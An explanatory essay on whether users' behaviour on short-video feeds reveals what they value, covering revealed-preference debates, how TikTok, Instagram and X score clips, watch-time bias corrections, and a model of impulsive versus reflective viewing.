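# Inferring what users value from what they do on engagement-driven platforms

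## What users do, what they enjoy and what they would endorse

Short-video services such as TikTok, Instagram Reels and Kuaishou give each user a feed, a stream of clips with no fixed end. Software called a recommender system selects and orders the clips, learning from what that user and others watch, skip and like. The people who build these systems mostly assume that this behaviour shows what users want. The assumption is convenient and often works, but it can fail because what people do on a feed may differ from what they enjoy and from what they would endorse on reflection.

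In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, and argue that it can still fail if it infers what they want from what they consume. They give the example of a party guest who sits near a bowl of crisps and soon eats nearly all of them. The well-meaning host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills it. The guest may love them, but may instead be hoping that the host will move the bowl, in which case refilling it makes matters worse. The same inference would probably have been fine with a bowl of salad.

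### One evening of scrolling

"What the user wants" can mean several things. Engagement is recorded behaviour on a platform, such as watch time, completions, likes, comments and session length. Intrinsic reward is the satisfaction a user gets from an item, which the platform does not log. A considered preference is what the user would choose with adequate information, options, reflection and self-control. Wellbeing is how well the person's life goes, and researchers measure it by mood, life satisfaction or mental health, not by anything on the platform. Revealed preference is the assumption that people's choices show what they want. An engineer who assumes this can treat engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

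Here, "intrinsic reward" means a user's satisfaction with a clip, which nobody at the platform observes. Readers who come from machine learning may confuse this with the term's meaning in reinforcement learning, where engineers train an artificial agent by scoring its actions. There, it usually means a curiosity bonus, an extra score that the agent earns for reaching situations it has not met before or could not predict. The designers know the exact value of this bonus because it is a number in their program.

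Suppose a user called Mara opens a feed at 10 p.m., intending to stay for fifteen minutes, and closes it at 11:30. The clips she sees include these four.

| Clip | Engagement | Intrinsic reward | Considered preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight outside a bar | Watched to the end, twice | Low: it made her queasy | Against |
| A one-line joke | Swiped away after four seconds | High: she got it at once | For |
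| Gossip about an actor | Watched to the end and liked | High | Against: with a clear head she would pick something else |
| A report from a war | Watched halfway | Low | For: she thinks she ought to know |

The platform has the engagement column and nothing else. Ranked by watch time, the fight does best and the joke worst.

The table leaves out wellbeing because it is better judged over weeks and months than clip by clip. Mara loses over an hour's sleep, which is bad for her whatever she watched. The war report leaves her anxious for days, and she would still choose to watch it. So even a considered preference can conflict with wellbeing. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds more generally that satisfying a person's preferences, even informed and rational ones, is not the same as making their life go well, since people sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. *Preference purification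 and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses his view at length.

### From shopping baskets to watch time

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the idea of revealed preference from 1938 onwards. A shopper who can afford either of two baskets and takes one of them reveals a preference for it. If the shopper's choices are consistent enough, an economist can summarise them with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the shopper always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Such a function only describes behaviour. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) points out that economists nearly always go further and treat revealed preferences as normative ones, meaning preferences that represent the person's true interests. This is harmless when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but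 less so when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, given that workers in surveys rate such shares, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. Laibson (2010), one of the co-authors, calls equating the two kinds of preference "a philosophical position", which an engineer can adopt without noticing.

Early recommender systems relied heavily on ratings that users gave. Developers later came to prefer implicit feedback, such as clicks and purchases, which users provide without any extra effort. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, were early critics of this shift, though they acknowledged its advantages. Implicit data is far more plentiful, it predicts future behaviour very well, and Xavier Amatriain, drawing on his experience at Netflix, had found it better than explicit ratings "almost always". They objected that developers ignored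 what users said when it conflicted with what users did. As an example, they cited a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company judged its recommender largely by whether people watched films, a measure that cannot distinguish subscribers who get value from the service from those who are addicted to it.

When a user says one thing and does another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the platform is right to follow the behaviour. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations that learn from it will entrench it. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the platform cannot tell them apart by collecting more behavioural data.

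A feed also strains the assumption more than a shop does. The shopper can see both baskets, while Mara sees one clip, cannot compare it with whatever the system might have shown instead, and gets the next one with hardly any decision on her part. Beshears and colleagues list passive choice first among the circumstances in which behaviour is a poor guide to interests (the others are complexity, lack of experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between now and later). Their evidence comes from retirement savings plans at four American companies. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%, a difference that is hard to explain by a change in the employees' interests.

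Behaviour can still be useful evidence of what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues, in a poster on their model, suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one, whereas clickbait can collect many views and have little value. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...*, still describe recommenders as narrowly behaviourist, even though platforms now mix in some surveys and quality signals. They contrast considered preferences with choices people make among "the options they notice". In their example, many users deplore the angry tone of online discussion but keep engaging with angry posts. Those users may underestimate the cumulative harm, lack better options, or give in to impulse. Lazar and colleagues add that users cannot express some values through any choice the platform offers, such as wanting a public sphere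 fit for democratic debate.

### Does the reflective self deserve priority?

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. They acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. They therefore stipulate that system 2 takes priority, and a sceptic can fairly ask what justifies that choice.

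An example from Beshears and colleagues shows how one person can come to hold both sets. They imagine someone who gives future losses and gains half the weight of immediate ones, and an investment that takes 4 units of utility and returns 6 one period later. Suppose the investment is closing the app at ten o'clock, with the benefit arriving the next day. At breakfast both the loss and the gain are in the future, so the plan is worth −½(4) + ½(6) = 1, and Mara resolves to stop at ten. At ten the loss is immediate, so closing the app is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1, and she keeps scrolling. She would have bound herself to the plan at breakfast if she could. Her choices at breakfast and at ten reveal conflicting preferences.

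*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives a reason for trusting each choice. One might trust the earlier choice because distance protects it from lapses of self-control, or equally the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from afar. The choices themselves cannot settle which should count. Asking the person doesn't help, because she has to answer ahead of time, at the same distance from the reward as the earlier choice. Asking her to judge that answer starts a regress.

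Stated wishes can also be poor evidence of what users value. A user who asks for more documentaries may be describing who she would like to be or how she would like a researcher to see her, or she may have watched too few documentaries to know whether she wants more. Even choices made in advance can depend on how people feel when they make them. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For any given delivery time, people who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than people who chose after lunch. An instruction to a feed might depend just as much on when the user types it.

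Infante and colleagues illustrate the point with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary customer in a cafeteria, takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with every relevant fact, unlimited attention and intelligence, and perfect self-control. He would not necessarily choose the same food wherever it stood. He knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but if reasoning does not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he still feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is in front, and he can follow it without making an error in reasoning. Infante and colleagues use this example to criticise what they call preference purification, the attempt to remove the errors from people's choices and recover the wishes of an "inner rational agent". They see no psychological basis for such an agent. They argue that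 two-system theories do not supply one, because the reflective system evolved as an addition to the automatic one and may be unable to produce coherent preferences by itself.

If that is right, a considered preference as defined above will sometimes not exist. Even with every advantage, Mara might have no settled ranking of the gossip against the war report. Defenders of purification can reply with the account in *The econ within or the econ above*, which is based on structural rationality (roughly, coherence among a person's attitudes) and needs no inner agent. Coherence may be easier to defend than a hidden reasoner, but there can be more than one way to make the same inconsistent attitudes coherent, and someone still has to choose among them.

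Overruling users' choices for their own good also raises the problem of paternalism. Infante and colleagues observe that calling adults' choices mistakes makes overruling them look less paternalistic. A parent who rations a two-year-old's chocolate, by contrast, overrules the child without claiming that the child has made a mistake. Thoma (2020) credits choice-based welfare economics with humility about other people's interests, and a company that sells its users' attention to advertisers has particular reason to be humble about its users' interests.

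These are good arguments against treating the reflective self as the real one, but they do much less to support ranking by engagement. A platform that maximises watch time favours Mara at eleven at night over Mara at breakfast, partly on the evidence of clips that she merely failed to stop.

### What each view would have a platform serve

A platform that agreed with Kleinberg and colleagues would serve what Mara's forward-looking self values, which includes more than worthy material. In their analogy, a sensible host refills the salad freely but still puts out some crisps. Similarly, the platform would still show Mara the joke, and perhaps a little gossip.

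A platform could avoid the dispute over choices by serving intrinsic reward or wellbeing instead. If it served intrinsic reward, it would show Mara the joke and the gossip, and if it served wellbeing, it might show her nothing after eleven. But it would have to measure these without relying on choices, and Bernheim argues that measuring wellbeing directly faces serious conceptual difficulties. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements of their own happiness also shift with what they are attending to, so self-reports depend on context, as choices do.

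Bernheim and Rangel keep choice as the standard without deciding which of a person's conflicting selves should count. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the setting, such as the time of choosing or the default, that may affect a choice but should not count in judging the result. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of the conditions that count. They prove that P* has no cycles, so a planner can use it however inconsistent the person's choices are. If Mara picks comedy over fights in the morning and at midnight, from a menu and from an autoplaying feed, the platform should serve comedy. If she picks gossip at night and war reporting in the morning, P* does not rank them, and the platform may serve either.

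That leaves a lot undecided. Bernheim and Rangel allow one kind of refinement, which is to discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misperceived what was on offer, through a failure of attention, memory or forecasting. In their earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of value in the presence of certain cues, so commitments made away from those cues are a better guide to what the person values. They favor those commitments because there is evidence of a malfunction, not because reflection outranks impulse. On a feed, taps on a clip with a misleading caption are easy to discard. Late-night scrolling in general is a much harder case, and treating it like drug addiction would require comparable evidence of a malfunction.

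Beshears and colleagues are more willing to infer what people's interests are, and they would draw on six kinds of evidence:

- models that estimate preferences and biases together;
- decisions people must make actively, with no default;
- the choices of experienced people;
- averages over many people;
- self-reports;
- the choices of informed people, along with expert advice.

Beshears and colleagues regard none of these methods as sufficient alone. Some apply to feeds better than others. A platform could ask Mara, before the first clip, what she has come for and how long she means to stay. The choices she makes after long experience are a less certain guide to what she values. New credit-card holders pay five times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that people learn what they want from a card, but Beshears and colleagues expect such learning in stable environments. A feed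 and its user keep adapting to each other, and years of use could build a habit as easily as good judgement.

Beshears and colleagues directly answer the objection that self-reports are cheap talk. In a survey from the early 2000s, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed in the previous year, stopping for at least a day. People also signal with their behaviour, and it would be strange to infer someone's interests without asking them. Beshears and colleagues would therefore give Mara's stated wish for less gossip "some standing", and presumably more if she had already tried to cut down. The platform would show her less gossip but wouldn't remove it entirely.

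Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the attack on purification, rejects the whole search for true preferences. In *The community of advantage*, Sugden (2019) judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give each person, including the opportunity to change one's mind, and holds that more opportunity is better than less. He argues that economists should advise the individuals concerned, not a planner acting for them. On this view, anyone who thinks Mara scrolls too much should raise it with her. He also doubts the significance of arguments for regulation based on people's wish to constrain themselves. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he adds that context-dependence "goes all the way down". What a person thinks matters in life also varies with the setting, so there are no stable underlying interests from which better reasoning could start.

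Sugden also doubts that Bernheim can separate misunderstanding from judgement as cleanly as he hopes. Bernheim helped run an experiment in which people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw its final payout or its rate of return. For people who misunderstood compound interest, the researchers took the payout valuation as correct. Sugden replies that payout and rate are two descriptions of one cash flow, and neither is more correct. Similarly, a user might accept spending ninety minutes a night on a feed but object to spending forty-five hours a month, though both describe the same use.

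Sugden does not write about feeds, but his criterion would seem to favour a wide choice of material, easy switching between ways of ordering it, and leaving that is as easy as staying. It would count against holding Mara at night to what she asked for at breakfast. It helps least with the ranking itself. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whom Sugden opposes, argue that a cafeteria director cannot simply give customers what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on where the director puts the food. This problem is acute for a feed, since ordering is most of the service. Ekstrand and Willemsen's suggestion that users choose among several recommendation algorithms would give users part of the decision. Those who choose nothing will still get a default, and somebody at the platform has to decide what it optimises.

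## How a short-video feed turns watching into a ranking score

By default, a short-video feed orders clips by a score. For each clip that could come next, the recommender system predicts how the user would react, then combines the predictions into one number. The clip with the highest number normally plays next. TikTok, Meta and YouTube publish outlines of this process but keep the numbers they use in it private. X (formerly Twitter) now publishes many of its numbers too.

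### From the catalogue to the next clip

Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, which the company updated in November 2025, describes four stages. The system first gathers reels the user might want, from accounts they follow and from material similar to what they recently engaged with. A model light enough to run on a large pool cuts these candidates to about 100. Other models predict the user's reactions to each remaining reel. The system then turns the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the reels by it. TikTok describes its For You feed in much the same way, except that its pool holds only videos that have passed moderation.

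X's feed, which mixes text posts with video, works in a similar way. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), the first stage narrows millions of possible posts to a small sample. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's code, reports that a few thousand candidates enter the later stages, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the user.

The models do not predict relevance as such. They predict particular actions, about sixty of them at X. TikTok's list includes liking, sharing, commenting, following the author, finishing the video, skipping it and watching for a certain time. The system then adds the predictions up:

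score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction, usually the probability of an action but sometimes an expected number of seconds. Each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. The models learn to predict the p's from past behaviour. At X, the w's are constants in a settings file, so they reflect the company's view of which reactions matter.

Platforms adjust the ranking after computing the sum. TikTok replaces top-ranked clips that are too similar to each other, for instance because they use the same sound. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and that of the third by about 0.44. When the clip plays, the platform logs the user's reaction. It adds the reaction to the history its models use to predict the user's next reactions, and later uses it as training data.

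### Two clips and one weight

Suppose the next clip in Mara's feed will be either the eight-second one-line joke or the forty-second fight outside the bar. The predictions and weights in this example are invented.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Joke | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 12% | 2% |
| Share | 5 | 3% | 1% |
| Tap "not interested" | −10 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Seconds watched | 0.01 per second | 6 | 30 |

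Without watch time, the joke scores 0.12 + 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.25 and the fight scores 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.03. Watch time adds 0.06 to the joke and 0.30 to the fight, for totals of 0.31 and 0.27, so the feed plays the joke first.

Now an engineer doubles the weight on watch time to 0.02, while the models' predictions about Mara stay the same. The joke scores 0.37 and the fight 0.57, so the fight plays first. The two clips tie at a weight of about 0.0117, and the fight ranks first at any higher weight.

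New log data can also reverse the order. With the weight back at 0.01, the joke plays first. Mara gets it and swipes after four seconds. The fight comes next, and she watches it twice, for a total of eighty seconds. Suppose the next update lowers the predicted watch time for a similar joke from six seconds to five and raises it for a similar fight from thirty to thirty-six. If nothing else changes, the next joke scores 0.30 and the next fight 0.33. The feed will now show Mara the fight first, even though she enjoyed the earlier joke and the earlier fight made her queasy.

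### The weights X has published

X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a share by copied link 20. The negative weights were larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report.

X's weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. X's developers added a comment to the code to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov notes that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 and the report subtracts about 0.012. A large weight therefore partly corrects for rarity, so the list of weights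 is not a simple ranking of what X values.

The same caution applies to dwell time, the seconds a user spends looking at a post. According to JOPR, its weight is only 0.004 per second, so it takes 125 seconds to match a certain like. But likes are rarely certain, and nearly every post gets some seconds. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like. (This is arithmetic on the published weights, and how the model scales its predictions could change the real balance.)

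Companies also keep adjusting these numbers. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026, X's weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and its penalty for "not interested" had grown to −55.72. Mick also found that one switch in the ranking was missing from the public code, so some guesswork remains even though X is unusually open.

The basic formula has been around for years. *What makes TikTok tick* reproduces a leaked TikTok version that the New York Times had reported, with terms for likes, comments, playing time and whether the user plays the video at all. Platforms have varied more in their use of passive attention. Twitter's 2023 code appeared to ignore dwell time, which is how long a user spends on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that this was a good choice because ranking by such signals amplifies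 "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking".

### When playback starts without a choice

A click on a page of thumbnails is evidence of a choice, because the viewer saw several videos and picked one. Todd Sherman, who leads YouTube's short-video product Shorts, compared Shorts with the main site in a 2023 question-and-answer video. According to ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* (2023), viewers of the main site see ten or twenty videos and must tap one to play it, while Shorts viewers swipe through hundreds of clips. A Shorts clip is already playing when the viewer first sees it, so the viewer only chooses whether to keep watching.

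The change removes the evidence of a choice but gives the platform far more data. A user who never likes or comments on anything still produces a watch time for every clip. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* contrasts TikTok with services where new users start by choosing whom to follow. TikTok starts by inferring interests from signals such as watch time, which leaves users with less explicit control over what they see.

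Many of the predictions are therefore about whether the user will stay or leave. Instagram predicts whether a user will watch less than three seconds of a reel. YouTube tells creators that viewers decide in the first seconds whether to stay. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists predictions of how long the user will watch, whether they will finish, and whether they will watch or skip. It also lists a prediction of how likely the user is to move on to the next reel. Meta does not disclose the weight on that prediction, but if the weight is positive, a reel can rise in the ranking because it keeps people in the feed, regardless of what they thought of it.

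### Correcting for length

Watch time depends on a clip's length as well as on the user's interest, a problem researchers call duration bias. Suppose one user finishes a nine-second clip and another leaves a sixty-second clip after nineteen seconds. The longer clip scores higher on seconds watched (19 to 9), but the shorter one scores higher on the share watched (100% to 32%). Ranking by seconds favours long clips, while ranking by completions favours short ones.

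Platforms make some allowance for video length. Instagram predicts whether a user will watch a reel for longer than 95% of users watched reels of the same length. According to YouTube's *Search & discovery tips*, YouTube's systems use both the average viewing time and the average percentage viewed. For longer videos, Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* predicts whether a user will watch for more than thirty seconds, based partly on how often they did so with videos of similar length.

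In the 2024 conference paper *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues object that the usual corrections for duration bias treat all completed videos as signs of equally high interest. In data from Kuaishou and WeChat's video service, people who finished a video were more likely to like or forward it if it was long. Finishing a short clip is weaker evidence of high interest because even a mildly interested user will get to the end.

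1. Define the counterfactual watch time, w, as how long the user would have stayed had the video been long enough. If the user left early, w equals the logged time. If they finished, the log shows only that w was at least the video's length.
2. Assume that each further second brings less reward than the one before, that every second costs the user the same, and that the user leaves when another second is no longer worth its cost. With a total reward of ω log(w + 1) and a total cost of cw, the user leaves at w = ω/c − 1. Here ω is the reward rate at the start and c is the cost per second.
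3. Put interest, r, on a scale from 0 to 1 by setting ω = 1/(−log r). Combining this with the previous step gives r = exp(−1/(c(w + 1))).
4. Train the model on r. For a video that the user left early, push the model's estimate towards the r that the formula gives. For a finished video, push the estimate above the r for its full length, without fixing how far above.
5. To predict actual watch time, convert the estimated interest back into seconds and cap it at the video's length.

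With c = 0.1, leaving the sixty-second clip after nineteen seconds gives an interest of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Finishing the nine-second clip shows only that interest was at least exp(−1), or about 0.37. The second user may have been either more or less interested than the first, and the model has to estimate which from the rest of the data. Finishing the sixty-second clip would put interest at 0.85 or higher. Medical statisticians similarly record that patients who outlive a study survived at least until it ended.

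The method improved predictions of watch time. Zhao and colleagues tested three recommendation models. With one of them, the method's average error on the Kuaishou data was 17.7 seconds, compared with 22.1 for a model trained on raw watch time. On the WeChat data, the errors were 8.0 and 9.4 seconds. With the same recommendation model on the WeChat data, where users had finished 45.5% of the videos, two of the older corrections ordered videos by watch time less accurately than no correction.

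It is less clear that the method recovers interest. The researchers had no direct measure of interest to test it against, so they built one from watch time. They counted a user as interested after a set number of seconds, or after the user finished a video too short to reach that threshold. The second step also assumes that people stop watching when a video is no longer worth their time, which is revealed preference again, applied second by second. The method would therefore treat Mara's long look at the fight as strong interest, even after correcting for the video's length.

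### What a stay or a swipe can mean

Suppose five people each watch a forty-second clip to the end:

- one enjoys it;
- one is trying to follow a recipe whose steps go by too fast;
- one is watching a car crash and cannot look away;
- one has put the phone down to answer the door;
- one is waiting for the surprise that the caption promised, and is disappointed.

All five produce the same watch time and completion. The fifth also violates the model's assumption that reward falls as the clip plays, because any reward comes at the end.

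Skips are just as ambiguous. A user may skip a clip because they dislike it, have already seen it, got the joke, or don't have headphones. They may also care about the subject but find it too sad to watch that night. Watch time cannot fall below zero, so an instant swipe looks the same whether the user was indifferent or disgusted. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and concentrate on the videos that people like.

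For thirty-second videos in both datasets, most users either left early or watched to the end. In these most common cases, watch time is therefore least informative about how strong the user's interest was.

Other signals can help a platform interpret watch time. A like makes it unlikely that the clip played while the user was away, and YouTube also asks some viewers to rate what they watched. But likes and ratings are much scarcer than watch times, so the platform has to predict them for most clips.

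### Fast reactions and the feedback loop

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that behavioural data is skewed as well as ambiguous. Automatic reactions (system 1 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model) happen more often and sooner than reflective ones, so they supply more of the data. They also vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, especially when people have a lot to take in. A recommender built to predict behaviour accurately will therefore learn mostly about automatic reactions, even if nobody at the company wants that.

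If Mara spends fifteen seconds on the average clip, her ninety minutes of scrolling contain 360 decisions to stay or swipe, most of them made with little thought. The platform records these but does not record her one considered decision of the evening, which was to stop after fifteen minutes.

Lerman offers a framework and a research agenda, but does not measure what share of the behavior in any platform's log is automatic. Platforms can also partly offset the skew by giving more weight to actions that take more deliberation than letting a clip run, such as searching for a subject, following an author or saving a clip. X does this with copied links. Fast reactions are not always misleading either, since Mara's pleasure in the joke was as quick as her swipe.

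The concern grows once the system acts on what it has learned. Lerman describes a loop in which people's behaviour trains the algorithm, the algorithm decides what they see, and what they see shapes their behaviour. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman cites, participants chose from a list of songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that gained an early lead became more visible and pulled further ahead. A song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site, and its quality, which the researchers measured in a separate control condition, was a poor predictor of its popularity.

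A large short-video platform encountered this loop when it tried to get people to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which the platform boosted short videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% relative to the control group, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

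Luo and colleagues think the reminders accidentally tested demand for celebrity videos. The recommender had been showing some users too few of these videos to detect that they liked them. When those users responded to the reminders, the system got new evidence and kept recommending related videos after the campaign. A late-night habit alone might explain why people kept watching, but it would less easily explain why the mix of videos in their feeds changed.

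Luo and colleagues treat the change as correcting a mistaken estimate, which improved the match between users and videos. That is a fair description if watching shows what users want. But the campaign assumed that many users would be better off asleep at three in the morning, and the responses used to retrain the feed could not show whether those users agreed.

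## Why longer sessions can mean less satisfied users

People watched more after the bedtime videos, and a platform that relies on revealed preference would count that as an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a user and a feed to work out when that conclusion would be right. The platform in their model means well but can observe only how long sessions last, so it chooses the content that makes them longest.

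### The two phases of a session

After each clip, the user's impulsive system 1 responds with probability p. If it does, the user watches the next clip without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. If system 1 does not respond, the reflective system 2 decides whether to continue. Only system 2's satisfaction counts as utility.

After each clip, System 2 still wants more with probability q, the content's span. While it wants more, each clip is worth v to it on average, and after that, clips are worth nothing. Watching a clip also means giving up W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.

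In the first phase of a session, system 2 still favors continuing, as does system 1, so it makes no difference which is in control. The user watches one clip for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of clips is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each brings a net gain of v − W.

The second phase starts when system 2 has had enough. The user would now like to leave, but can do so only after a clip that leaves system 1 cold. The chance of at least one unwanted clip is p, the chance of at least two is p², and the expected number is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). Each of these clips costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

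expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It cannot switch off system 1, but it bases this decision on the expected utility of a visit, including the effects of system 1's impulses. If that utility is negative, the user stays away.

### Two feeds with the same average session

Suppose Mara's time is worth 1 per clip (W = 1), the average clip is worth 1.5 to her, and q is 0.9, so she wants ten clips on average. The first four rows of the table show what happens as the platform moves to increasingly moreish content. The last row shows a feed that holds her reflective interest for longer and has no impulsive pull.

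| Moreishness p | Span q | Clips she wants | Unwanted clips | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0.9 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Starting from the first row, the platform can get to fourteen clips in two ways. One cuts Mara's utility from 5 to 1, and the other raises it to 7. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the two changes would look equally good in an experiment that compares only that average.

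A platform cannot generally infer how much users value a feed from the full distribution of session lengths, because p and q affect session length in the same way. The distribution would distinguish the two feeds in this example, where the standard deviation is about 10.5 clips for the moreish feed and 13.5 for the other. But a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 produces exactly the same distribution as one with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9. If the average clip is worth 3, the first feed gives Mara a utility of 16 and the second gives her 1. The value of a clip does not appear in the formula for session length, so it could also double without changing how long she stays.

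The fourth row shows how the model explains people quitting suddenly. As content becomes more moreish, Mara's sessions get longer for as long as she keeps visiting, so engagement peaks at the last point where she still visits, when her utility is exactly zero. If the content becomes slightly more moreish, she stops coming, and her average session drops from fifteen clips to none. The platform gets no warning, because engagement rose steadily until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

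A platform that cared only about watch time would also stop at p = 5/6, so good intentions don't change the result here. In the model of *Addictive Platforms*, by contrast, companies knowingly make their services worse but harder to put down, and more competition can push them to do this more when attention is scarce.

Some moreishness can be good for the user, because a clip that appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the average value of a clip rises with moreishness, as v = 1.5 + 0.4p. At p = 0.5, Mara's session is 11 clips long and her utility is 6, both higher than at p = 0. Beyond that, her sessions keep growing while her utility falls, until she quits at a p of about 0.9, when sessions average between 18 and 19 clips. Because her sessions lengthen both before and after p = 0.5, session length alone doesn't show where more moreishness starts to make her worse off.

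### When engagement is a safe guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content available gives the user less utility than the best content available, it must be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value per clip, or both. If the engaging content is no more moreish, its longer sessions must come from a longer span. A longer span would make the user better off if each clip were worth at least as much, so each clip must be worth less.

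The second case involves no loss of self-control. Someone who wants to fix a tap might need five short videos worth 2 each (q = 0.8, utility 5) or ten rambling ones worth 1.3 each (q = 0.9, utility 3). A platform that maximises engagement picks the rambling ones. Mara would be worse off even at her most disciplined, so a tool that strengthened her willpower would not help.

They also prove a more reassuring result. Suppose no available content has a moreishness above α, and the average value of all of it lies within β of some common figure v₀. Then a platform that maximises engagement costs the user at most

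2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the expected session length on the feed that is best for the user. Take v₀ = 1.5 and T = 10, so that the best feed is worth about 5. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.28. Raising β to 0.1 raises the limit to about 2.1, because a small shortfall in value recurs with every clip. With the original β and an α of 0.8, the limit is above 6, and the guarantee is empty.

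The conditions are hard to meet. A catalogue of calculus tutorials might meet the first, but is unlikely to meet the second if some teachers are much better than others. A general short-video feed probably meets neither. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms find out what kind of content they have, for instance by asking users how they feel after sessions of different lengths, or by checking whether longer sessions coincide with fewer visits.

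### Breaks, autoplay and menus

The model also covers design choices. If a platform mixes several kinds of content at random, the mixture's p, q and v are the weighted averages of the values for each kind. A reminder to take a break then counts as a clip with no moreishness and no value that never satisfies the user's appetite for content, so its q is close to 1.

If one item in ten is a break, the averages on the feed with p = 0.8 become p = 0.72, q = 0.91 and v = 1.35. Mara's utility rises from 1 to about 1.3, and her sessions get slightly shorter. On the feed with p = 0, the same breaks reduce her utility from 5 to about 3.9, because they interrupt her when she would have left at the right time anyway. Autoplay, by contrast, raises p. If a platform switches it on and viewing of celebrity gossip grows much more than viewing of science videos, that is some evidence that the gossip is more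 moreish.

A page of thumbnails gives system 2 a real choice, but any one of them might catch system 1 first. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% with three thumbnails and 89% with ten. The number of thumbnails that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. But a user who fears being drawn in may become pickier when the menu is longer, and leave unless something on it is really good. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which a longer menu makes the user watch less and benefit more.

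### How well the assumptions hold

The model treats clips as independent draws from an unchanging pool, so the tenth clip is as moreish as the first. That is more plausible for TikTok than for Instagram. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots, found that Instagram sessions tended to start with messages and posts from accounts people followed, which they rarely regretted, and then drift towards less valuable activities. On TikTok, people mostly watched recommended videos from strangers throughout. The last minutes of an Instagram session are therefore probably worth less than the first, and a single average value hides that difference.

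Another oddity is that system 2's interest stays at full strength until it vanishes. Kleinberg and colleagues work through a version in which each clip is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. As moreishness rises in this version, the user plans to leave earlier, one clip at a time. Session length climbs, drops by one clip, and climbs again, while utility declines smoothly. Session length still collapses to zero at the end, when the user gives up the app. If the first clip is worth 3, each later clip is worth 90% of the last, and W is 1, the expected session is 21 clips just before that collapse.

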